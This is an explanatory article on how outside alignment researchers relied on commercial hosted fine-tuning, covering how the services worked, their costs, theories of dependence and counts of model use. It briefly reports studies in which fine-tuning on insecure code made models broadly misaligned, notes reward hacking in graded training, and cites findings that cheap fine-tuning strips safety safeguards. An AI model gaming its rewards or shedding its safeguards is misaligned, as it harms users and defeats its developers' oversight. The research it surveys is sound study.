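# Dependence of independent alignment research on commercial model providers

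## What hosted fine-tuning is and who outside the companies used it

Between about 2021 and 2026, researchers outside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran training experiments on AI models that those companies owned. The companies sold training as a service, mainly to businesses that wanted a model fitted to their own documents or customers. University groups could buy it on much the same terms, so the researchers were usually customers of the companies whose models they were studying.

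Much of their work is alignment research, the study of whether AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to make them do so. An independent researcher is someone who studies a model without working for or taking direction from the company that made it. Independent researchers may still receive money, mentoring, or compute credits (free or discounted use of the company's service) from that company.

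### Weights, closed models and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weights determine how likely each possible next token is. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's output comes close to what the trainer wants.

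A provider is a company that sells access to a model running on its own or a partner's computers. A model is closed if the provider keeps the weights to itself and customers can reach the model only through a service, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone who accepts the licence for an open-weight model can download, run and change it; most of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are open-weight. Providers also revise models without changing their names, so researchers who need a model to stay the same ask for a snapshot, a dated and fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

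Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. A business might use it to get summaries in a consistent format. It appeals to alignment researchers because they can change one thing about a model's training, keep everything else the same, and look for effects on its other behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, and trained a comparison model on secure answers. The model trained on insecure answers then gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. They use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow bad task.

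An experiment like that has to change the model's weights, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-4o. Hosted fine-tuning makes the experiment possible without access to the weights. The user sends data to the provider, which trains the model on its own machines and lets the user query the changed model.

### A hosted job, step by step

The user first writes a training file. Each line holds one example conversation, with a message and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones. The user uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and then starts the job with a second request that specifies the file, the snapshot to train and the training method.

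OpenAI's computers now work through the examples, often several times (one full pass is an epoch), and adjust the weights to make the supplied answers more likely. When the job ends, the user receives a name made up of "ft:", the snapshot, the customer's organisation and a short code. The user puts this name in a request in place of an ordinary model's name, and the changed model answers. In the sample job in OpenAI's guide, ten passes over a very small file took about fifteen minutes from request to finish. Larger files take hours. A fine-tuned model can be fine-tuned again, so a researcher can train a bad habit into a model and then try to train it out.

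The user gets a job record that only partly describes the training run. It gives the number of passes, the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment), the random seed and the total number of training tokens. It also gives a learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of the adjustments, but not the base rate being multiplied. Someone who wanted to repeat the run on another model with identical settings would have to guess the base rate.

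Customers have no access to the model's weights, before or after training. They also can't see its activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between a question and an answer, which researchers inspect to learn how a behaviour arises inside a model. The training method can differ between providers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a study from May 2026, describes OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs as changing the full set of weights. Google Cloud has customers choose an "adapter size", a setting for a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

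Hosted fine-tuning also limits which points in training researchers can study. OpenAI saved a copy of the model at the end of each pass through the training data and kept only the last three copies. To trace how misalignment builds up during training, Betley and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model, which they could test every ten training steps.

Providers also inspect the fine-tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in thirteen categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. This could hinder researchers who deliberately train a badly behaved model to study it. The checks OpenAI ran at the time did not stop the insecure-code experiment, since Betley and colleagues could still query models that offered violent advice.

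OpenAI promised customers in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that tuned models would remain "entirely under your control". The passage is mostly about business data, and as a promise about privacy it is reasonable. But customers have little control for research purposes, because they can choose what to ask the model but cannot copy it, inspect its internals or move it to another machine.

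### Training on answers and training on grades

The steps above describe supervised fine-tuning, where the user supplies the right answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the user supplies questions and a way to grade the model's answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a repeated cycle in which the service draws several answers to each question from the model, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and the service adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

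A grader can be a simple rule, a short program or another language model with a marking scheme. OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model's verdict (yes, no or needs review) matches the reference exactly. The other half is a second model's rating of the explanation, from zero to one.

The two methods have different objectives. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, supervised fine-tuning raises log p(y\* | x), averaged over the training examples, where y\* is the answer in the user's file. Reinforcement fine-tuning raises the average of r(x, y), where r is the grader's score and the model itself produces the answers y. Supervised fine-tuning therefore requires the researcher to write out the behaviour the model will copy, while reinforcement fine-tuning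 needs no demonstrations and will strengthen an answer that earns a high score by exploiting a gap in the marking scheme. This is called reward hacking, and it is a traditional concern of alignment research.

Reinforcement fine-tuning also cannot teach a model a task it never gets right, because there are no good answers to strengthen. OpenAI warns customers that if a model's success rate on a task is 0%, it will stay at 0%.

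### What the companies let outsiders train

Of the three companies, OpenAI was the first to open its models to fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a forum announcement from mid-2021, offered training of three smaller versions of GPT-3, called Ada, Babbage and Curie, to everyone with access to the company's programming interface (API). Customers had to apply for Davinci, the largest version. OpenAI charged for queries but not for training, and the announcement included a contact address for people who wanted to use the feature in academic research. In this first version, a tuned model could not be trained further. That December, OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) announced that the service was open to all API customers.

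OpenAI added fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). GPT-4o became tunable on August 20, 2024, with a snapshot dated two weeks earlier. The analyst firm Constellation Research then listed eight tunable OpenAI models, including one snapshot of GPT-4 and three of GPT-3.5. Later that year OpenAI added training on images (*Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*, 2024).

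In 2025 OpenAI added supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reported that only organisations verified by OpenAI could use the reinforcement service. Microsoft also sold reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini through its own cloud (Microsoft, 2026).

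An early version of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* listed only Gemini 1.0 Pro. Later Google Cloud documentation gives limits for five models of the 2.0 and 2.5 generations, allowing up to ten million text examples in a single dataset.

Anthropic never offered this range. It opened only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, to fine-tuning, and only through Amazon. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a preview in July 2024 and general availability that November. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, limited training and validation data to a combined 10,000 lines, according to its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. That limit would have been enough for the 6,000 insecure-code examples, but not for a second dataset that Betley and colleagues used, which had 14,927 number sequences.

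In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what fine-tuning eight developers allowed. Its entries for the three closed providers match the companies' own pages, and can be compared with the model the institute considered each company's leading one.

| Provider | Leading model in the comparison | Models that outsiders could fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
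| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano (supervised); o4-mini (reinforcement) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite (supervised) |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon (supervised) |

The list may be missing some OpenAI models. Neither it nor OpenAI's own guide includes GPT-4o, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports results from GPT-4o models trained through OpenAI's API. Either OpenAI continued to allow training on older models after they were no longer listed, or the training took place earlier.

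The table does show how far access lagged. In August 2024 an outsider could fine-tune GPT-4o, a frontier-scale model, meaning one about as large and capable as the strongest on sale at the time. Fifteen months later, Google was the only one of the three companies that still let customers fine-tune its leading model. OpenAI's tunable models were a generation old, and Anthropic's had been small from the start. OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026.

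### What one experiment cost

The price of a supervised job depends on the amount of text. Google Cloud states the rule outright: billable training tokens are the tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes. OpenAI charged in the same way, so

cost = examples × tokens per example × passes × price per token.

The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so one training pass would use 1.8 million tokens, assuming 300 tokens per example. In August 2024 OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o, so one pass would cost $45 and three would cost $135. During the first weeks OpenAI also gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day, more than half of what a single pass needed.

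A publishable experiment takes more than one job. A group might train one model on insecure code, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user explicitly requested, running each job five times with different random seeds. Those fifteen jobs would cost $675 at one pass each. Testing the models afterwards costs very little. In the test from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, each model answers eight questions thirty times. At 200 tokens per answer, the 240 answers would total 48,000 tokens and cost 72 cents per model at OpenAI's 2024 price of $15 per million output tokens, plus a few cents for the questions.

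Reinforcement training was more expensive, and its cost was harder to predict, because OpenAI charged for training time. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives a rate of $100 per hour of actual training on o4-mini. In its example, a job takes six hours, four of them billable, and costs $400. Customers who used an OpenAI model as the grader also paid for that model's tokens. According to VentureBeat, customers who shared their training data with OpenAI got a 50% discount.

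The obvious alternative was to rent processors and train an open-weight model. When GPT-4o became tunable in August 2024, a natural candidate was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the month before. It has 405 billion weights, which occupy 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre processor that year, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and cloud companies usually rent them out in machines of eight. Even the cheaper method, which freezes the weights and trains a small add-on, needs two machines unless the researcher compresses the model first. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, two machines cost $48 an hour. Training all the weights takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, because the computer must also store the pending adjustments and a running record of past ones. This requires about 6,500 gigabytes, so the researcher would need at least eleven machines, at a total of $264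 an hour.

These figures are rough and depend on the rental rate, but they do not support the idea that the price of computing time alone kept outsiders out. The example's 1.8 million tokens are a small load for sixteen such processors. Renting them for three hours, most of it spent on loading and checking, would cost $144, close to the price of three hosted passes.

Hosted fine-tuning saved more on the work around the training run than on the run itself. A team that rents processors needs someone who knows how to spread a model over sixteen of them, and it pays rent while that person learns. The machines also have to be on whenever anyone wants to query the tuned model, which costs about $8,000 a week at the assumed rate. A tuned GPT-4o cost nothing while nobody was using it, but AWS required customers to buy reserved capacity before they could query a tuned Claude 3 Haiku, so the Anthropic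 route kept one of the main drawbacks of renting.

### The people who used it

Researchers appear to have been a small minority of the customers, judging by how the companies presented the product. OpenAI's announcements feature a tax-preparation app, a job site and a Korean telephone operator. One product on the 2021 page, Elicit, is linked to alignment through its developer, Ought, a nonprofit interested in the subject. Elicit is a tool for searching research papers, and it used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise their claims, not to study the model's behaviour.

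The *Nature* article by Betley and colleagues better illustrates who used hosted fine-tuning for research. Its nine authors' affiliations include Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley; the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit in London; universities in Warsaw, London, Toronto and California; and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. None is affiliated with OpenAI, whose models produced the headline results. A collaboration spread across these institutions has no shared computing cluster, but it does not need one with a hosted service because anyone on the team with the account's key can start a job or query a finished model.

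The same convenience helped other groups build on the result. Betley and colleagues published their datasets, and a training file for a hosted service is a text file that the next group can upload unchanged. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes one such reuse. The researchers paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code examples, which produced a misaligned "teacher". They then had the teacher write sequences of numbers and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

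Fellowships, some of them run by the providers, brought in another kind of user. MATS, the best known, pairs people new to alignment research with experienced mentors for a project of about three months, and some scholars stay longer. Setting up a large open-weight model on rented machines can take several weeks of that time. A hosted job returns a model the same day, so trying an idea that fails takes an afternoon and costs perhaps $45.

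## When using a company's model becomes dependence

A research project depends on a company's model when it needs something that the company controls and that the researchers cannot get elsewhere without unreasonable expense or effort. The amount of use is a poor guide to dependence, because a group can query a model every day without depending on the company, or come to depend on it after a single $45 fine-tuning job. Dependence is better judged by how much of the research would survive if access ended, and whether the group has any say in that. Two older theories, one about people and one about organisations, help to make the terms of this definition precise.

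### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship and derived it from dependence. Sociologists of the 1950s often ranked the members of a community by how powerful they were. Emerson objected that calling a person powerful makes no sense without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another.

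Actor A depends on actor B more, the more A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and less, the more easily A can reach those goals some other way. In symbols,

D(A, B) = f(m, v),

where m is how much A has invested in the goal, v is its availability outside the relationship, and f rises with m and falls with v. Emerson left the exact form of f to experiment. The cost of the alternatives counts too. An employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer, provided that taking one of them would not cost much in travel or the like.

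B's power over A equals A's dependence on B: P(B, A) = D(A, B). A and B usually depend on each other, and B's advantage is A's dependence minus B's. A large provider's dependence on a single research group is close to zero. A few hundred dollars from one customer among thousands makes little difference to OpenAI. The company may also value the group's findings, but it can get findings from other groups.

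Emerson defined one actor's power over another as the amount of the other's resistance it could overcome, so an actor can have power without ever using it. A provider can therefore treat researchers well for years while they remain entirely dependent on it.

Emerson's theory fits model providers imperfectly because it concerns demands, in which B wants something and A gives way. A company that retires a model usually wants nothing from the alignment researchers who were using it, and may not know they exist. The harm comes from losing the resource, and a later theory of organisations is more useful for that case.

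### The supplier's discretion

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) built on Emerson to explain organisations' behaviour by who controls the resources they need. Their resource dependence theory keeps Emerson's two variables, importance and alternatives, and adds the supplier's discretion over who gets the resource. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, illustrate the role of discretion with electricity. Every organisation needs it, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it to one of them, so the need gives the company little power over them.

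A model provider has discretion if it can end, limit or reprice access without the researcher's consent. OpenAI, unlike a utility, had no duty to keep selling fine-tuning.

Pfeffer and Salancik also divided a resource's importance into two parts: its share of everything the organisation takes in, and its criticality, which is how well the organisation could carry on without it. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that an input can be a tiny part of the total cost and still be critical. This is often true of hosted fine-tuning. The training bill may be $135 in a project whose main expense is several months of salary, but the project has no result without the trained model.

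A critical resource causes no trouble while its supply is ample and steady. In Pfeffer and Salancik's account, vulnerability comes from the chance that the supply will change. OpenAI's range of models available for fine-tuning mostly grew between 2021 and 2025, which probably made this risk easy to overlook.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviewed every article in 29 journals that cited the 1978 book on resource dependence theory, and found that the vast majority cited it only in passing. Pfeffer had already complained that the theory was turning into a metaphor. Studies that did derive hypotheses from the theory, mainly about mergers, alliances, company boards and the replacement of executives, largely supported them, and Nienhüser also judged the theory well confirmed. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) was more cautious, because the original tests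 on mergers and boards compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms inside them.

All of that evidence is about organisations very different from a five-person alignment project. The theory's predictions may not hold for such a project, though its distinctions still apply.

### Three questions to ask of a project

To judge whether a research project depends on a company's model, one can ask how much the project needs the model, whether anything can replace it, and who decides on access.

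Whether researchers need a particular company's model depends on the claim they want to make. A group studying whether training on bad medical advice can make a language model deceptive can start with any capable model it can train, but it needs GPT-4.1 to find out whether this happens to GPT-4.1.

Researchers who chose a closed model such as GPT-4.1 for its benchmark scores may also need it less than they think. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that reported performance alone is generally a bad reason to pick a closed model over an open-weight one, because providers disclose too little for a reliable comparison.

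Whether anything can replace the resource depends partly on cost, as in Emerson's definition. The most complete replacement would be a frontier-scale model of the group's own, which it could not afford to develop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined conference papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Among the papers that reported how many processors they used, the median was four.

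Outsiders therefore have to work on models that somebody else built, but they can still choose whose and on what terms. They might move to another company's hosted service or train an open-weight model on rented machines. Training takes hardware and expertise, though *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that companies now run existing open-weight models for customers cheaply. How good these replacements are is a separate question, but even a perfect one is no use to a group without the money, time or staff to switch to it. Switching might take a week for a laboratory with its own cluster and an engineer, but it might end the project of a fellowship scholar who has three months and one account.

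A provider's control over access also comes in degrees. Once a group has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take the copy back, although the licence still applies. A hosted model is available only as long as the provider chooses to offer it. Using a snapshot keeps the model from changing but doesn't guarantee how long it will remain available. An agreement to keep a model running for, say, two years would fall between these cases. It would limit the provider's discretion during that period, but the project would still need the model just as much.

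### Use, funding and lock-in

A research group that uses a company's model heavily does not depend on it if the group can easily switch to another. For example, a group might spend thousands of dollars having GPT-4o summarise documents, then switch to a competitor's model the following week with little harm to the work.

Dependence on a company's funding differs from dependence on its models, because money from one source can replace money from another. Jaquette's example is a professor who needs a grant and can apply to several foundations, and so depends less on any one of them. A group that loses a grant from OpenAI can run the same experiment with a foundation's money, but no grant can buy access to GPT-4.1 if OpenAI no longer sells it. A provider could also fund a project that uses only open-weight models, in which case the group would depend on the provider's money but not its models.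 Compute credits fall between the two kinds of dependence, since they are funding that researchers can spend with only one provider. Corporate funding is common in the field. Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for about 1,000 papers, of which about 29% had corporate support and roughly 85% had government support (some had both).

Lock-in is the difficulty of switching that a group has created through its own earlier choices. Two years of published results on one snapshot make switching much harder, because every new result has to be comparable with them. Training files add little difficulty, because another service can usually read them after small changes. Emerson's definition of dependence includes such difficulty, since it makes the alternatives less available, so lock-in tends to increase dependence, but each can exist without the other. A group that has built all its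 tools around a downloaded Qwen model is locked in without depending on a company, because no company can withdraw the model. A group that studies GPT-4.1 depends on OpenAI from its first day, before it has invested anything.

### Three invented projects

A group might train open-weight models and use GPT-4o only to score 12,000 answers for signs of misalignment. The group needs a grader because that is too many answers for the team to read, but the grader doesn't have to be GPT-4o. OpenAI has complete discretion to retire the model, but this hardly matters to the group, which could have another model score the answers and check a few hundred by hand.

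A snapshot of a company's model can be critical to a research group even when it is a small part of the work. For example, the group may have used the snapshot to grade models' answers a year ago and now want to compare new models with the scores it published then. If it switches to a stricter grader, the new models could look worse than the old ones even if they perform equally well. The group can avoid this problem if it saved last year's answers, because the replacement can grade both sets.

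A second group's whole project is to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples and test the result. This project depends on OpenAI about as much as a project can. The group keeps its dataset and the answers it recorded, but nobody can ask the trained model a new question once OpenAI stops serving it. If a reviewer asks four months later for a comparison model trained on harmless data, and the fine-tuning service has closed to the group by then, the group cannot train one.

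How bad this is depends on what the paper claims. If the claim is about language models in general, the group could still rerun everything on a large open-weight model, but no other model can substitute for GPT-4.1 if the claim is about GPT-4.1 itself.

The third group finds an effect in GPT-4.1 and then repeats the experiment on an open-weight Qwen model. If the effect appears in both, the general claim no longer depends on OpenAI, because other researchers can check it on their own machines and look inside the Qwen model for the cause. The claim about how strong the effect is in GPT-4.1 still depends on OpenAI's service.

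The repetition could also fail. If the Qwen model shows no effect, or a much weaker one, the third group still needs GPT-4.1 to study its original finding and to work out why the two models differ. So it cannot know how dependent it is until it has the Qwen results. It also made the discovery on the closed model, and may not have made it on Qwen.

These cases suggest judging dependence claim by claim, because losing a provider could undermine one claim in a paper and leave another intact.

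Emerson described four ways to even out an unequal relationship, and the third group used one of them, cultivating alternative sources. The weaker side can also stop wanting what the stronger side provides, which here means giving up questions about closed models. It can make the stronger side want something from it, as when a provider comes to rely on a group's findings. Or the weaker parties can combine, for example by negotiating for access together.

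Emerson distinguished all of these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values until the stronger side's demands no longer hurt. If a group drops every question it cannot answer using the service, and comes to feel that the remaining questions were always the interesting ones, it is more comfortable but just as dependent.

### Which models scientists use

Researchers report which models they used in their papers but seldom mention what they would have done without them. Use is therefore much easier to count than dependence. In the largest count so far, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21.34 million scientific articles for the names of 98 language model families, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen.

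Some model names are also ordinary words. "Solar" nearly always refers to the sun, and only occasionally to a language model called SOLAR. Dunivin trained one small model to identify whether an ambiguous name meant the language model, and another to separate papers that used the model from those that only mentioned it. A third removed statements in which authors disclose that ChatGPT helped them write. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. In tests, the model that separated use from mention agreed with its reference labels 89% of the time. Most of those labels came from a DeepSeek model, whose output Dunivin had compared with 150 passages labelled by hand.

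About 40% of the papers used a single model family, and these are more revealing because their authors had to choose one. GPT models appeared in 80.9% of them in 2023 and in 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then open-weight families together had reached 44.0%, and Qwen alone accounted for half of that. Dunivin reports that the open-weight share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026 in a subset of papers for which the author's country is known. This 2026 figure is lower than 44.0% because the country is missing for most of that year's Qwen papers.

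Among 2026 papers that used several model families, 64.6% used GPT, 62.1% used Qwen, and 87.2% used at least one open-weight family. GPT was still the most common family in both groups, but its lead over the open-weight models was much smaller than in 2023.

Hao and colleagues found a different order in the 5,889 papers they examined, with Llama used most and GPT second. In a smaller count, reported in *Position*, Xu, Ding and Bu (2025) found that more preprints named closed models than open ones.

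| Study | Papers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunivin | 157,446 papers from all fields, January 2023 to June 2026 | Use of a model family, anywhere in the text | GPT first; open-weight families in 44.0% of single-family papers in 2026 |
| Hao and colleagues | 5,889 papers accepted at eight AI conferences, 2022–2024 | Models used in papers about foundation models | Llama first, GPT second |
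| Xu and colleagues | 6,198 preprints, up to June 2024 | A model's name in the title or abstract | 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones, 933 both |

Much of the disagreement comes from who is in the sample. People who publish at AI conferences often want to examine a model's internals or retrain it, so open weights suit them. Dunivin's sample also includes papers by doctors and social scientists who want a tool that works. Xu and colleagues found this split in their own data, with closed models more popular in research on computers and society and on human-computer interaction, and open ones more popular in machine learning.

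The selection rules push in the same direction. Hao and colleagues chose papers by keywords in the title or abstract, so they would miss a medical study that used GPT-4 to sort patient records and named the model only in its methods section. Their sample also stops in 2024, when Llama's share of Dunivin's multi-family papers peaked at 58.7%. That share fell to 41.3% in 2026.

Dunivin could not observe why scientists increasingly used open-weight models, but the pattern of use suggests motives other than escaping dependence. After adjustment for field and date, papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. The first group was no more likely than the second to use open-weight models from elsewhere, although one would expect a difference if openness were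 the attraction.

Dunivin concludes that dependence is being "distributed rather than dissolved" as researchers move from GPT to Qwen or DeepSeek. That is only partly right by the definition used here. Alibaba cannot take back a Qwen model that a group has already downloaded, but a group that needs an up-to-date model still depends on Alibaba's decision whether to release the weights of the next one.

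These counts are of limited help for alignment research. None separates out alignment or safety papers, and no published count seems to do so. The nearest category in Hao and colleagues' study is "security", which also includes threat detection and privacy. The counts also don't measure dependence. Dunivin's definition of use covers fine-tuning a model, testing it and using it as a tool. The group with the GPT-4o grader and the group that repeated its finding on Qwen would both be counted as having multi-family papers, even though their dependence differs. The paper from the group that fine-tuned only GPT-4.1 would be counted as a single-family GPT paper, as would one by a sociologist who had ChatGPT sort survey answers but could have used almost any model.

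*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about models from papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025, and is the closest thing to a count by type of experiment. Interventional findings, which come from changing something and observing the effect, were spread across the open-weight models and almost absent for closed ones. Fine-tuning is an intervention, so projects like the second group's were probably rare at that conference. A small field could still rely heavily on hosted fine-tuning without affecting these totals much. Interviewing researchers about their access is a better way to find out.

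## How available access influences the choice of research questions

Hosted fine-tuning may have affected what alignment researchers studied as well as how they studied it. Researchers choose projects partly by what they can afford and carry out, and hosted fine-tuning made it cheap to train a capable model on a small dataset and then test how it behaves on something else. This argument implies that researchers ran more experiments of this kind than they would have without the service.

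The conclusion that hosted fine-tuning influenced which questions researchers chose is harder to check than the premises behind it, because nobody can observe what the same researchers, with the same interests and models, would have studied without hosted fine-tuning. A long list of papers that used OpenAI's service would not establish the conclusion, since the researchers might have run the same experiments on open-weight models.

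### What researchers needed in 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, October 2023) provides the most direct evidence that access affects the choice of projects. It predates most of the well-known fine-tuning studies. It sorts the ways of working with a model into five categories, which also make it easy to see how much of the range OpenAI's service covered.

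| Category | What the researcher can do | What OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts, read answers, see how likely each token was, change how the model picks tokens | Most of this |
| Fine-tuning | Train on right answers, on rewards, or with a training objective of the researcher's own | Right answers; from 2025 also rewards, for o4-mini; no objectives of the researcher's own |
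| Inspecting | Look at weights, activations and gradients (the adjustments that training would make) | None |
| Modifying | Change weights or activations and watch the effect | None |
| Information | Learn about the training data, design and training procedure, or compare related models | Several sizes of some models, and little else |

Bucknall and Trager checked which kinds of model access researchers had used in published work. They collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had released since 2020, filtered them for relevance, and added relevant papers that cited them. By April 2023 they had 66 papers: 25 on interpretability (explaining how a model works inside), 19 on alignment, 15 on evaluation and 7 on robustness. Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the papers and studied models built by their own organisations in 26 of those.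 Academics wrote 18, using open models in ten and an API in five.

None of the 19 alignment papers accessed a model through an API, although almost three quarters involved fine-tuning. The sample cannot serve as a baseline for the later growth of research on hosted fine-tuning, because it started from the publications of organisations whose staff often had their own models and little need for an API. Bucknall and Trager also reserved the label "alignment" for work aimed at improving a system's behaviour. They might well have classed a study of how GPT-3 generalises as evaluation, a category in which five of the 15 papers used only an API.

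The interviews are more informative because they cover projects that researchers didn't pursue. Bucknall and Trager interviewed twelve researchers, of whom six worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Eight had their main post at a university, though two were on sabbatical at a company. Seven interviewees, all academics, described access as a major factor in which projects they pursued. One recalled that their laboratory had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another, who studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, found the largest open models too expensive and complicated to train, and expected to drop a project if there was no practical way to fine-tune. A third wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the API offered only supervised training.

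Some research agendas disappeared for lack of access. Seven of the twelve gave the example of studying abilities that appear only in the largest models, which academics could query but not examine closely.

Twelve people are too few to show how common such decisions were, and the interviewers' questions about access probably brought these cases to mind. Still, the cases are specific, and a count of published papers would miss these abandoned projects. The interviews are good evidence that access affects some researchers' choice of projects some of the time, which is all the premise requires.

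One interview also shows how hard it is to isolate access as a cause. The researcher had tried to improve language models using feedback written by language models, but got mediocre results with InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. The group returned to the idea when ChatGPT became available through the API. ChatGPT was both newly available and a better model, and either fact could explain the decision.

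Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue similarly that unequal access to computing power and leading models affects which questions university researchers can pursue and who can pursue them. Their article draws on other people's studies and contains no new measurement of research topics. They also acknowledge that commercial AI tools lower some barriers while raising others. This fits hosted fine-tuning, which let a small group train a model it could never have built, but only in the ways the provider allowed.

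### Data goes in and behaviour comes out

Hosted services let researchers train a model on data they supply and then query it. This suits research on generalisation, meaning how training on one thing changes behaviour on another, because researchers can ask the model questions that differ from the training data in a planned way.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) formally defines one version of this design. One procedure turns a hidden fact into training examples, none of which states the fact. A different procedure turns it into test questions that the model should be able to answer only if it has worked out the fact from the examples. In one experiment, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities, which the training data referred to by number. The examples gave distances and directions, such as the 16,900 kilometres between "City 50337" and Sydney, but no single example revealed that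 City 50337 was Paris. After training on 25,225 examples, GPT-3.5 did better than a guessing baseline at naming each city's country and typical food.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the same approach in *The Reversal Curse* to find a failure to generalise. They trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, the model scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

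A more elaborate design tests whether models have information about themselves that another model could not learn from their behavior. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an even number. It then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The advantage disappeared on some harder questions. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user 76.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Llama.

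These three studies needed a way to submit training data and a way to query the resulting model, and OpenAI sold both. Other studies used the same services to test whether fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that it can, for less than $0.20.

Price still affected the details of experiments. Berglund and colleagues explain that cost led them to test fine-tuning instead of pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. *Connecting the Dots*, a study about capable models, focused on GPT-3.5 partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4. It trained GPT-4 less often to save money, and left it out entirely of an experiment in which a model learns mathematical functions from up to 96,000 input-output examples.

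All three groups acknowledge credits from OpenAI, and two also thank the company for access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, which Binder and colleagues received through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. The opportunity to experiment on GPT-4 therefore depended partly on whom OpenAI chose to support. Many groups could have afforded the ordinary service without credits, at least for a small study on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4o.

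The table below lists these studies, two later ones that also used OpenAI's service, and two from 2026 that studied similar questions using open-weight models.

| Study | Group | Models trained | Access and known credits | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
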